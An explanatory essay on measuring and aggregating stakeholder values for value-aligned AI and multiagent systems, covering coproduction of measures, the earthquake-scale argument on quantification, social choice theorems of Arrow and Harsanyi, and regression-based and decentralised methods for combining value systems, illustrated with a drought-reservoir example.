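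The hospital project tries to recover the groundings from the doctors' judgments. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) proposes that doctors label cases and an evolutionary algorithm search for the formula that best fits the labels, so the doctors never have to write one themselves. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) uses regression to estimate how well each action would serve each value for a given patient. The program then offers the user all the *Pareto-optimal* actions, meaning those for which no alternative is at least as good on every value and better on at least one.

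This avoids fixing weights for the principles, but the researchers go too far in claiming that the resulting protocol is aligned with all four by construction. An action that scores 0.9 on beneficence and −0.8 on autonomy can be Pareto-optimal alongside one that scores 0.5 on both. A doctor who picks the first gets a protocol that overrides patients' wishes. The regression can also hide disagreement. If half the doctors label a case +1 for autonomy and half −1, the expected label is 0, the same as for an action that does not affect autonomy.

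There can be good reasons to set values from above. Osman describes simulations intended to bring new firefighters closer to their department's values, and a department can reasonably ask that of recruits. But patients have not joined the hospital's staff, so its doctors' agreement on what quality of life means is weaker support for applying that meaning to patients.

### The case for coproduction

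Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) argue in *Democratising Measurement* that people affected by a measure should help make it. They are concerned with *thick concepts*, which both describe and evaluate. Their main example is "wellbeing", and "fairness" is another. Researchers can turn such a word into a technical term, defend their own definition, or settle its meaning through a legitimate political process that includes everyone with a stake.

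Alexandrova and Fabian prefer to settle definitions through the political process when research is close to policy, because a definition then gives somebody power. A government that adopts life satisfaction as its measure might make therapy a condition of unemployment benefit if research identifies mental illness as the main cause of dissatisfaction. No definition of wellbeing is uncontroversially the best, and people other than researchers also know something about it. They accept that a technical definition may be fine in highly theoretical work. An alignment measure used to control a reservoir or guide treatment directly affects what is done, so their argument fully applies to it.

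A method called *coproduction* shares power and responsibility among the public, service providers and researchers, and recognises that these groups know different things. Researchers tried it with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship and wanted a measure of "thriving". A first survey drew 1,550 responses. A working group with equal representation of people with experience of hardship, charity staff and academics then held 23 interviews and agreed on a preliminary theory. Twelve more people with experience of hardship scrutinised the theory at a workshop, and the group put the final version to a second survey.

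Tennison (2025), in *The thick and thin of public involvement*, distinguishes "thin" involvement, which collects people's surface reactions and takes them little effort, from "thick" involvement, which demands careful thought. Getting both reach and depth is a common difficulty, and Turn2us addressed it by combining surveys, which reached many people, with working group meetings, which went into depth.

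The project produced a definition of thriving and some draft questions, but no validated scale. It shows that people with very different backgrounds can agree on what a value-laden word means in their setting, but not whether they can turn that meaning into a good measure. Alexandrova and Fabian separate three tasks: defining the concept, representing it on a scale, and devising procedures for applying the scale. They expect people with lived experience to contribute most to the definition and the procedures, and say that such experience "does not typically extend to representation".

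### The argument from earthquakes

Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, thinks the difficulty lies in representation. He uses "quantify" strictly, to mean being justified in measuring something on at least an *interval scale*, where equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius meets this standard, unlike a ranking from "mild" to "severe".

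People who want stakeholders to shape measures disagree about how. Some would survey stakeholders, and others would involve them in the design. Some would consult only a measure's users and subjects, while the philosopher Andrew Schroeder would use the values of the democratic public, because measures tailored to particular groups may undermine trust in science. According to Ohnesorge, they all assume that there are several workable ways to quantify something, and that stakeholders can pick the one that suits their values. He calls this the "basic premise" and says nobody has given evidence for it.

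His evidence against it is the history of measuring earthquakes. Early scales ranked an earthquake's *intensity* at a given place by its effects. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, with criteria ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic". Citizens sent in reports, and maps of intensity helped locate faults and dangerous areas. But there was no evidence that the step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as the step from 7 to 9, and the same earthquake at the same place could be given different levels depending on which criterion was used.

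In 1935, Charles Richter introduced *magnitude*, a single number for the whole earthquake:

$$M = \log_{10}\frac{A}{A_0(d)},$$

where $A$ is the largest swing on a seismogram at distance $d$ from the epicentre and $A_0(d)$ is the swing that a standard shock would cause there. Keiiti Aki's later *moment* scale measures the source itself, multiplying the area of the fault that slipped by the distance it slipped and the rigidity of the rock. Different instruments in different regions give consistent results, and differences on the scale have a clear physical meaning.

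To quantify earthquake size, seismologists had to redefine it, from what happens to people at the surface to what happens at the source. The new numbers were of little use for mapping local danger. Ohnesorge generalises from this to a dilemma. If quantifying something requires redefining it, and the redefined quantity frequently fails to serve stakeholders' values, then scientists must either frequently refrain from quantifying or give up the demand that their measures align with those values. He still thinks that measures need political legitimacy, and suggests looking for a standard that leaves researchers free while they design a measure but ensures that the result serves stakeholders in the longer term. He does not work out this standard.

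### Does it apply to moral values?

Ohnesorge first concludes that the basic premise is sometimes false, and one case is enough to show that. But the dilemma requires the premise to be *frequently* false, and the evidence for that is thin. One of his own examples even supports the premise. A country's carbon emissions can be counted as what it emits in producing goods or as what was emitted in producing the goods it consumes. Both definitions yield tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they assign responsibility to different countries. A political process could choose between these at least two workable ways of measuring emissions.

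Ohnesorge could answer that scientists had learned to measure carbon dioxide long before anyone argued about who was responsible for it. But many groundings of moral values also rely on things we can already measure, such as the litres in a village's tank or the tasks a volunteer has done. Stakeholders only have to choose what to calculate from them. Osman mentions the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index as rival formulas for income inequality. All three use income data, which can't by itself determine which one a community should care about.

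The objection is stronger against a different step, the one from litres to equity. Litres have a proper scale, but this does not make equity measurable on one. Under the drought district's grounding, equity can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 or from 0.8 to 0.9, and no instrument can establish whether these are equal improvements in equity. Seismologists' measurements could converge because there was a fault underground, but there may be nothing comparable for measurements of equity to converge on.

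Any measure that takes an average depends on the spacing between grades as well as their order. Suppose residents grade each week's water sharing as bad, fair or good. One schedule produces a bad week and a good one, and another produces two fair weeks. If the grades count as 0, 1 and 3, the first schedule has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. If they count as 0, 2 and 3, the second has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. Both sets of numbers respect the residents' order. A floor or a comparison of worst cases needs only that order, at least within a single value, because the worst week is bad under the first schedule and fair under the second whatever the numbers.

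The history of seismology supports using such modest scales. In this century, researchers revived intensity scales based on people's reports because they needed them to reduce earthquake risk. An ordered scale that residents can check may likewise be enough to keep a water system within acceptable limits, even if its values cannot be meaningfully averaged.

The hospital could also run parts of Ohnesorge's test. It could check whether doctors give a case the same label a month later, and whether different wards agree. If the labels vary, the hospital would have good reason to distrust any formula fitted to them, though consistent labels would not prove that beneficence can be measured on an interval scale.

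Ohnesorge's paper appeared online in August 2025 and seems to have drawn no direct published reply. Alexandrova and Fabian had anticipated part of the objection, conceding that coproduction may reduce technical validity. They would accept this rather than give measurement specialists undue authority. Alessandra Basso and Alexandrova take a similar line in a more recent paper. According to LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026), they use the World Inequality Report 2022 to show that the demands on a measure conflict and require case-by-case compromises. This reasonably describes how people build measures of inequality, but it does not establish that the compromises yield an interval scale.

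### What to ask stakeholders

Stakeholders can judge some of the technical content if the designer presents it as concrete cases. Osman and d'Inverno's property for sharing work evenly requires the difference between the actual shares and equal shares to stay below a threshold. They suggest calculating this difference with either the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes from information theory, or the earth mover's distance, which measures how much work would have to be reassigned to make the shares equal.

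Suppose three volunteers share 20 tasks. On one rota they do 10, 10 and 0, and on the other 14, 3 and 3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares is 0.41 for the first rota and 0.28 for the second, so the second is fairer by this measure. The earth mover's distance ranks the first as fairer, because if a transfer between any two volunteers counts the same, equalizing the shares means moving about 6.7 tasks on the first rota and 7.3 on the second. Volunteers don't need to know either formula to say whether it is worse for one person to do no tasks or 14.

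Good cases have to distinguish between the views stakeholders might hold. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) builds clinical dilemmas in which at least two values conflict. These show which value people consider more important. To find out what people mean by a single value, the designer needs cases like the two rotas, where different readings of that value give different answers. Many formulas may fit the first batch of answers, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues expect a shortage of data at the hospital. The designer should then find new cases on which the remaining formulas give different results and take those back to the stakeholders.

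Stakeholders can also set red lines. Residents can say that nobody should go without drinking water, and patients can say that a doctor must never lie to them, without assigning a number to either. But they need to know what they would have to give up to keep a red line.

It makes less sense to vote on an *estimator*, a method for calculating a quantity from limited data. Whether a thousand simulated droughts are enough to detect a one-in-five-hundred chance of an empty tank is a mathematical question that a vote can't settle. Stakeholders can still say whether a missed shortage or a false alarm worries them more, and the statistician can choose the method accordingly.

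Few stakeholders would notice some of the problems with how alignment scores are scaled. In Osman and d'Inverno's example, a community meets the property for give and take to degree 0.5 and the one for sharing work to degree 0.9, with importance 1 and 0.5. They multiply each degree by its importance, add the results, and divide by the number of properties, which gives 0.475. But a community that met both properties perfectly would score only 0.75, because the weights add up to 1.5 and the divisor is 2. This doesn't matter when the designer compares two policies for one community, but it makes comparisons between communities with different weights misleading. Specialists should be the ones to check for such problems.

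However, the specialist should not make the final decision alone. Alexandrova and Fabian point out that patients often help to draft a health questionnaire, but statisticians then drop a question the patients consider crucial because its statistical properties are poor. A designer could likewise drop a test case because an otherwise convenient formula fits it badly. Before doing so, the designer should explain the problem to the people who supplied the case and let them object, since the formula may be wrong.

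## How can different stakeholders' values be combined?

Suppose the farmers, the households and the conservation group have each chosen how to measure what they care about and scored three schedules for sharing the reservoir's water. Schedule A provides plenty of water for irrigation but leaves the river low, C gives every group the same modest score, and B lies in between. The table shows the scores and three simple ways to combine each row into one number.

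| Schedule | Farmers | Households | Conservation group | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 60 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 140 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

Maximizing the sum of the scores (the utilitarian rule) selects A, maximizing the minimum (the egalitarian rule) selects C, and maximizing the product selects B. Economists call the product *Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash. It depends on proportional changes, so doubling one group's score makes up for halving another's. Moving from A to B lowers the farmers' score by 30% and the households' by 17% but quadruples the conservation group's, so the product more than doubles.

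### What the scores have to mean

Suppose the conservation group reports the same opinions on a scale three times as long, so its scores become 3, 12 and 15. The sums become 19, 24 and 25, and the utilitarian choice switches from A to C. All the products triple, so B still has the highest product. B's minimum score rises to 5, which ties it with C.

Adding scores only makes sense if one point means as much to the conservation group as it does to the farmers, which requires an *interpersonal comparison* of units. Taking the minimum requires a comparison of levels instead, so a farmer at 5 has to be as well off as a household at 5. The product requires neither comparison, but each group's scale needs a meaningful zero. If the conservation group adds 10 to all its scores, nobody's opinion has changed and the sums keep their order, but A now has the highest product (660, against 490 for B and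 375 for C).

In bargaining theory, each party's zero is what it gets if the talks fail. Suppose a court already guarantees the river a flow worth 3 points to the conservation group. Option A then leaves the group worse off than no deal, and the group gains only 1 point from B and 2 from C. If the other groups' zeros stay where they were, C has the highest product of gains, at 50 against 35 for B.

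Scores that a program learns from people's choices rarely support such comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat two scoring functions as equivalent if they produce the same ranking. By that standard, the tripled scores describe the conservation group as well as the original ones do, so the designer needs a further reason for adding either set to the farmers' scores.

One remedy is to rescale each group's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, but adding an option that nobody proposes to adopt can then change which option wins. With three schedules, the rescaled totals are 2 for A, 1.15 for B and 1 for C. Suppose we add a fourth schedule, D, which sends all the water down the river and scores 0, 0 and 5. This lengthens the farmers' and households' scales, and the totals become 2 for A, 2.28 for B, 2.33 for C and 1 for D. C now beats A, even though D itself comes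 last.

### Arrow: rankings alone are not enough

A designer who distrusts all such comparisons might use only rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has a price. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, and we want a rule that accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a consistent collective ranking. Arrow adds three conditions:

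- *Unanimity*: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence*: the collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose strict preferences always prevail.

No rule can do all of this. For example, suppose the farmers rank the schedules A, B, C, the households B, C, A, and the conservation group C, A, B. Majority voting then puts A above B, B above C and C above A, so it produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

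Other rules run into the same difficulty. Suppose that whenever the farmers and the households agree, they get their way. Both prefer B to C, so B must go above C. If A also goes above C, the farmers have prevailed on that pair against both other groups. Otherwise, B must go above A, and the households have prevailed on that pair against both other groups. By independence, the same group will prevail on the same pair however anyone ranks the third schedule, and a similar argument extends its power to every pair. Unanimity gives all three groups together the power to decide, and repeating the argument shows that smaller sets also have this power, until one group has it alone.

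The theorem shows that rankings contain too little information for a rule with all these properties. It does not rule out a compromise between people with different values. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) points to Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's framework, which allows scores and comparisons between people. The sum, the product and the minimum all use such information, so a designer who chooses one of them avoids Arrow's result but has to justify the information it adds.

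### Harsanyi: an argument for adding

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 starts from richer preferences and reaches a positive result. It assumes that each person ranks risky prospects, or *lotteries*, by expected utility, and that the collective ranking does so too. It also assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective is indifferent as well. Collective utility must then have the form

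$$W = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i + \beta,$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $\alpha_i$ is a weight and $\beta$ is a constant. The indifference condition makes $W$ depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes both the list and $W$ in the same proportions, and only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like that. If the collective must also prefer whatever everybody prefers, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

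This conflicts with the minimum rule. Suppose a tanker driver can take a full load to one of two villages, which gives that village a value of 10 and the other 0, or divide the load, which gives each village only 4 because of delays. Tossing a coin for the full load gives each village an expected value of 5, so both prefer the toss. But whichever way the coin lands, one village will get 0, so a planner who maximises the expected minimum will divide the load against the wishes of both.

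The planner could instead apply the minimum to the villages' expected scores. The toss then gets 5, while sending the load to either village for certain gets 0. But a planner who follows expected utility can never strictly prefer a toss to both of its possible outcomes. The economist Peter Diamond argued that preferring the toss is reasonable because it gives both villages a fair chance. Anyone who agrees with him has to reject Harsanyi's assumption about the collective ranking.

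The theorem also doesn't settle how much each person counts. With equal weights, the formula picks A from the drought table, but it picks C if the conservation group has a weight of 3. Tripling a group's weight has the same effect as tripling its utility scale, so we still need a way to compare utilities between people. Sen also objected that utilities inferred from choices under risk need not measure how well off people are.

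People may also be unable to compare some options. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) represents such a person by a set of utility functions. It cites a result of Danan, Gajdos and Tallon that each utility function the planner uses must be a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set. The paper adds a second kind of unanimity, under which the planner may not call one lottery at least as good as another if no individual does. Under the resulting rules, the planner must consider every combination of individual functions, so people's doubts carry over into the collective judgment.

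### Combining people and values in different orders

So far each group has had a single score. If people have several values, the designer has to combine scores across both values and people, and the order can matter, as it did for the norm that the farmers and the conservation group rated in opposite ways. In an extreme case, one person gives a norm 1 for equity and 0 for river health, and another gives it 0 and 1. If the designer takes each person's minimum over the values and then averages over people, the result is 0. If the designer averages over people first, each value gets 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5.

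The 0 means that the norm fails each person on at least one value, and the 0.5 means that each value has some support in the group. Sierra and colleagues allow both routes, each with one function for the first stage and another for the second, which makes four aggregation functions. Barez and Torr avoid the issue by using plain averages at both stages.

When a designer combines values by taking the minimum and combines people by taking the mean, averaging over people first never gives a lower score than taking each person's minimum first. This is because each person's minimum is at most that person's score on any given value. A designer who wants a norm to pass a threshold can therefore improve its chances by averaging over people first.

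### Value systems as a regression problem

While the rules above combine verdicts on options, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) combines the value systems behind those verdicts. It assumes that everyone considers the same values and the same alternatives. Each person has two tables. One contains the person's groundings, recorded as how far each alternative promotes or demotes each value. The other records the priority of the values, either as positions in a ranking or as pairwise preferences from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference.

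The method aggregates the two tables separately. Let $x_{ij}$ be entry $j$ in person $i$'s table, $w_i$ that person's influence, and $s_j$ the unknown entry in the consensus table. The program looks for the table that minimises

$$U_p(s) = \Big[\sum_i w_i \sum_j |x_{ij} - s_j|^p\Big]^{1/p}.$$

This is a form of regression. If we stack everyone's entries in a column $b$, and a suitably weighted identity matrix for each person in $A$, the task becomes minimising $\lVert As - b\rVert_p$, which can be done efficiently. We can use linear programming for $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, a formula for $p = 2$, and iteratively reweighted least squares for other values of $p$.

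The parameter $p$ determines how much large disagreements count. At $p = 1$ each entry of the consensus is a median, and at $p = 2$ it is the weighted mean. As $p$ grows, the largest distance dominates, and in the limit each entry becomes the midpoint between the two most extreme people. Suppose three stakeholders want the river to have a weight of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9:

| $p$ | Consensus | Total distance | Largest distance |
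|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues, following earlier work in social choice, call $p = 1$ utilitarian and $p = \infty$ egalitarian. The names fit if a person's dissatisfaction is proportional to the distance between their value system and the consensus. They can mislead a reader who has the drought table in mind, because the regression doesn't measure how anyone fares. The conservation group's value system might be close to the consensus, and the resulting schedule could still leave the river dry.

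The median also differs from a sum of welfare scores because it would stay at 0.2 if the third stakeholder wanted 0.3 instead of 0.9. The median is therefore hard to manipulate, and the third stakeholder gains nothing by claiming to want 1. The same exaggeration raises the consensus from 0.4 to 0.43 at $p = 2$, and from 0.5 to 0.55 at $p = \infty$. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) warn in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that a single misreport can significantly change the egalitarian result.

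### What the regression finds in real data

The 2024 paper applies the method to an energy consultation that the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held in 2020. Residents divided 100 points among six policies and gave their reasons. Earlier researchers had used these answers to estimate the value systems of 795 residents, covering cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. A value's importance to a resident was the total points they gave to the policies for which that value seemed relevant to them. For example, if a resident gave four policies 30, 40, 10 and 20 points and cost-effectiveness was relevant to all four, its importance was 100.

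At $p = 1$, cost-effectiveness and nature shared second position in the consensus ranking, and the other three values shared third. At $p = 2$, cost-effectiveness (average position 2.14) moved ahead of nature (2.53). At $p = \infty$, all five values tied at position 3, the middle of the scale. The largest gap between a resident's position for a value and the consensus position fell from 3 places at $p = 1$ to 2 at $p = \infty$, while the average gap rose by 8%.

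The consensus on which values matter to which policies was less useful at the extremes of $p$. Each entry in a resident's table was 1 for "relevant" or 0 for "not relevant", and no entry had a majority of ones, so the median was 0 and the midpoint 0.5 everywhere. Only the mean preserved the share of residents who linked a value to a policy, such as the 45% who connected leadership with letting the municipality take charge. The paper reports that the average gap grew sevenfold between $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, although its table of means implies a rise from 0.09 to 0.5, or a little over fivefold.

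The second application uses the European Values Study and treats 34 countries as the individuals. The share of a country's respondents who consider religion important serves as its preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness". This is a crude measure, as the researchers acknowledge by presenting the case only as an illustration. The consensus preference for religiosity depends on $p$ and on whether countries count equally or by population:

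| $p$ | Countries count equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, Europe's combined values favor permissiveness at $p = 2$ and religiosity at $p = 3$. At $p = \infty$ the weights make no difference, because in the limit the formula depends only on the largest distance, regardless of the country's population. The figure of 0.58 is the midpoint between Czechia at 0.22 and Georgia at 0.94, so the other 32 countries could move anywhere between those two without changing it.

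Even the preference for religiosity at $p = 1$ with equal weights is arbitrary. In the country figures that Lera-Leri and colleagues published in 2022, the two middle values are Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51. Because the number of countries is even, every value between those two minimises the total distance equally well. The program returned 0.504, but 0.49 would have been an equally good consensus and would have reversed the preference.

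The egalitarian solution can be ambiguous too. The 2022 paper gives 0.234 as the consensus among non-religious Europeans on how acceptable divorce is, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the 2024 paper gives 0.159. Both can be optimal because the objective at $p = \infty$ is the largest disagreement in the table, which concerns parenting by homosexual couples. The entry for divorce can be anything from about −0.02 to 0.33 without creating a larger disagreement. A designer can remove this ambiguity by finding the midpoint of each entry separately, which gives about 0.16 for divorce.

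The same $p$ may also affect the two tables differently. Lera-Leri and colleagues find that the $p$ whose consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes differs between groundings and priorities. With population weights, $p = 2.5$ gives a consensus closer to the egalitarian extreme for groundings but slightly closer to the utilitarian extreme for priorities. They advise designers to plot these distances before choosing $p$.

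### When the consensus loses what people agree on

Combining groundings and priorities separately can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Suppose the farmers care only about harvests and the conservation group only about the river. The farmers think a rule moving irrigation to the night is good for harvests (+1) and bad for the river (−1), while the conservation group thinks the reverse. Each group therefore scores the rule +1 on the only value it cares about. At $p = 2$ or $p = \infty$, however, the consensus weights the two values equally and scores the rule 0 on both, so the consensus value system is indifferent to a rule that everyone supports.

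Abia and colleagues describe a related problem. Two people may both put security first, one because he wants widespread gun ownership for self-defence and the other because she wants strict gun control. The consensus will keep security at the top but may give it a meaning that neither of them holds. Abia and colleagues suggest aggregating personal groundings only when these differ slightly. They also suggest choosing the consensus whose *decisions* are closest to those that the individual value systems would produce. That would solve the night irrigation problem, since both groups' own systems approve the rule.

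With three or more values, the result may be incoherent. Suppose three equally influential people rank equity, river health and harvests in the same circular pattern as in the example for Arrow's theorem, and report each pairwise preference as 1 or 0. At $p = 1$ the regression follows the majority on each pair and returns the cycle. At $p = 2$ it returns the same cycle with preferences of two thirds, and at $p = \infty$ it rates the two values in every pair equally. The Dutch case avoids this problem by using positions in a ranking, and the European case avoids it because it has only two values.

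*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) discusses this general problem of collective inconsistency. Its distance-based rules also minimise the total distance from what individuals submit, but consider only consistent collective judgments. The best-known example for rankings, the Kemeny rule, picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements. Arrow's theorem implies that the rule must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions, and it violates independence. Searching through whole rankings also takes more computation than treating each pair separately, which matters when time is short.

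### Several agreements instead of one

A compromise may be coherent and still represent nobody. If half the district wants the river to have a weight of 0.1 and the other half wants 0.9, the mean of 0.5 is far from what anyone wants. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a similar warning about evaluation. In its hypothetical example of two equally large groups, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still predicts the overall figure of 50% perfectly.

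*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets clusters of people keep separate value systems. It defines a society's value system as a shared grounding, a set of value systems based on that grounding, and a function that assigns each person to one of those systems.

The decentralised method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues lets groundings differ as well. Each participant, or a software agent acting for her, has a table of groundings, a list of weights that add up to 1, and a limit for each on how far she will concede. The algorithm works as follows:

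1. It links two participants if both their groundings and their weights are closer together than the stricter of their limits.
2. Each participant moves a little towards the people she has links with. A second, gradually weakening force pulls her back towards her original position.
3. The algorithm puts any number that has left the permitted range back inside it, then redraws the links from the new positions.
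4. It repeats the last two steps until the positions settle. People who are still connected, directly or through others, share one agreement.

The strength of the pull depends on how much a person cares. If person $i$ originally scored an alternative $x_i$ on some value and gives that value a weight of $\omega_i$, the utility of a group score $x$ is

$$-\left(\frac{x - x_i}{1 - \omega_i}\right)^2.$$

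A similar formula applies to the weights. If the links remain stable enough and certain other conditions hold, each group converges on the agreement with the highest total utility for its members.

In the researchers' example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four are in one group, maximising their total utility gives a rating of about 3.1, while the plain mean is 3.5. The friend with a weight of 0.6 has four times the influence of the friend with 0.2. It may seem reasonable to give people who care more about safety more say in what it means.

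The same idea is harder to defend when people are agreeing on the weights. With two values, the formula gives Georgia, where 94% of respondents are religious, about 35 times as much influence as Lithuania, where 48% are. Members with one-sided value systems dominate any group they join, unless the other members' limits keep them out.

The limits may also protect people less than they appear to. The researchers define the problem as finding agreements within everyone's limits, but the rule for updating links uses the differences between people's current positions and doesn't check how far the agreement is from where each person started. Suppose four people with equal weights score a pumping norm at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for equity, and each accepts a difference of up to 0.35. Neighbours are close enough to link, so the four form a chain and converge on 0.45. The people at both ends have then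 moved 0.45, which is more than the 0.35 they accept. A designer should check the result against the original positions before claiming that everybody has accepted it.

### How the groups turned out

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on a version of the Dutch data with 876 participants. Nobody had asked the participants how far they would concede, so the researchers set the same limits for everyone, based on the distances between pairs of participants. With limits at the first quartile of those distances, the algorithm formed 45 groups, many with a single member. The median gave eight groups, the third quartile three, and the maximum one. The average distance between two group members' groundings was 0.84 with eight groups, 1.86 with three, and 2.47 with one.

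They compared the results with those of the regression method by calculating each person's utility, where 0 is a perfect match. The regression at $p = \infty$ kept everyone's utility for groundings between −12.33 and −8, which avoided extremely low utilities but left nobody with a good match. At $p = 1$ the spread was widest, and some utilities were very low. The decentralised method gave most people higher utilities for groundings than the $p = \infty$ regression. With 8 or 45 groups, it also left fewer people with low utilities for the weights.

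This comparison favours the new method in two ways. It scores both methods by the utility function that the new method was built to maximise, while the regression minimises something else. Smaller groups are also easier to satisfy, since a consensus in a group of one matches its only member perfectly. The fairest test of the algorithm itself would compare one group with one regression. The better scores with eight groups mainly show that the residents' value systems are too varied for a single consensus to fit them closely.

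The researchers preferred the eight groups because they balanced satisfaction and simplicity. They ranked the six policies for each group with TOPSIS, a standard method that favours options close to an ideal one and far from the worst. Becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands came first in one group and last in another, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

The same procedure produced 11 groups, two groups, or one group for the 36 countries in the European Values Study. When there were two, one contained mostly Western countries and the other contained mostly Eastern countries, along with Italy and Portugal. Even with two agreements, the range of utilities was much narrower than under the regression.

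The paper states that the more religious group judged both divorce and adoption by homosexual couples more favourably, but the group labels are almost certainly swapped. In the country figures from 2022, religious Georgians rate divorce at −0.50 and adoption at −0.71, while religious Danes, in a much less religious country, rate them at 0.53 and 0.25. A system that relied on the published labels would attribute each group's moral views to the other.

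### One reservoir, several groups

Several agreements are most useful when the decision can be divided. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if one group predominates in each. The drought district could likewise let each farming cooperative choose its own irrigation hours. On a larger scale, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues for many AI systems that each follow norms people have agreed on for that system, instead of one powerful system that follows everyone's aggregated preferences.

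To set the reservoir's total release, the district must then combine the groups' agreements. Lera-Leri and colleagues propose this two-stage procedure as future work, and it requires deciding how much each group should count. Suppose 60 farmers form one group that gives the river a weight of 0.1, while three conservationists who want 0.9 refuse to compromise even with each other, so each forms a separate group. Counting every group equally gives an average of 0.7, so the three gain by staying apart. Counting every person equally gives 0.14, the same as averaging everyone's weights without forming groups.

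Grouping people first is still worthwhile because it shows how the district's residents disagree. If most residents are near 0.14, a single compromise will suit them, and the council can focus on protecting the few who lose. If residents are split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, a weight of 0.5 would match nobody's view, and the council might do better to alternate between the two sides' schedules or pay one side for giving way.

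## Can stakeholders agree on the rule that will combine their values?

In the drought table, adding the scores selects schedule A, multiplying them selects B and taking the minimum selects C. If the groups could agree on a rule before using it, they might accept the result even when it went against them. But they would need another rule for reaching that agreement.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists three things to settle before making a collective choice. *Standing* is whose values count, *measurement* is how to find out what those values are (for example, by a vote, a survey or watching what people do), and *aggregation* is how to combine them. A democracy gives standing to eligible voters, measures their values through their votes and aggregates them with an electoral system. A market measures values by what people spend, so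 richer people's values count for more.

Baum argues that a designer cannot settle these questions by appealing to society's aggregate values, because the answers determine what those values are. If the district wants to vote on whether a downstream fishing village should have standing, it must first decide whether the village can vote. Mahendra Prasad calls this the "democratic imposition problem". A procedure needs legitimacy, but someone has to impose values to set it up.

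The argument shows that stakeholders cannot choose the first rule collectively. It does not settle whether they could later use the designer's rule to choose a different one.

### A vote on the rule

In a 1962 book quoted in *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out that a group also needs a rule for its constitutional decisions and asked, "How is the rule itself chosen?" They then concentrated on decisions that have everyone's consent, which avoids the question.

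In the drought district, everyone can see which schedule each rule would produce. If each group votes for the rule that gives it the best schedule, the farmers and households vote for the sum and the conservation group votes for the minimum. The sum wins by two to one, exactly as schedule A would have won a direct vote, so the vote on rules repeats the groups' disagreement about schedules.

The district could require unanimity instead, so that no group can outvote another. Then whichever rule the designer makes the default stays in place, and he can truthfully report that no other rule had everyone's support. If the default is the product, the conservation group blocks a move to the sum and the farmers block a move to the minimum. The farmers block both alternatives to the sum, and the conservation group blocks both alternatives to the minimum.

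### Rules that survive a vote

Barbera and Jackson ask which rules a society would keep if it could use them to change them. In their model, $n$ people vote on whether to replace the status quo with some change. A voting rule is a number $s$, and the change passes if at least $s$ people vote for it. When people choose the rule, they do not yet know what the proposal will be. Person $i$ knows only the probability $p_i$ that she will favour the change. She gets a utility of 1 if the outcome is the one she favours and 0 otherwise, so her expected utility under rule $s$ is

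$$U_i(s) = p_i \Pr(\text{at least } s-1 \text{ others favour it}) + (1-p_i)\Pr(\text{at most } s-1 \text{ others favour it}).$$

A rule $s$ is *self-stable* if, for every alternative rule, fewer than $s$ people prefer the alternative. No alternative can then get the $s$ votes needed to replace the existing rule.

Once people know which side they are on, a vote on the rule has no effect, at least under majority rule or anything stricter. Supporters of a proposal who have enough votes to relax the rule also have enough to pass the proposal. If a proposal is going to pass, its opponents are too few to tighten the rule. The groups in the drought district already know which side they are on because they have seen the schedules.

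If everyone has the same $p_i$, majority rule is self-stable, however high or low $p_i$ is. When $n$ is even, the rule that requires exactly half is also self-stable. In any split of opinion, each person is more likely to be on the larger side, so each wants the larger side to win. Even very cautious people therefore don't want a high barrier to change.

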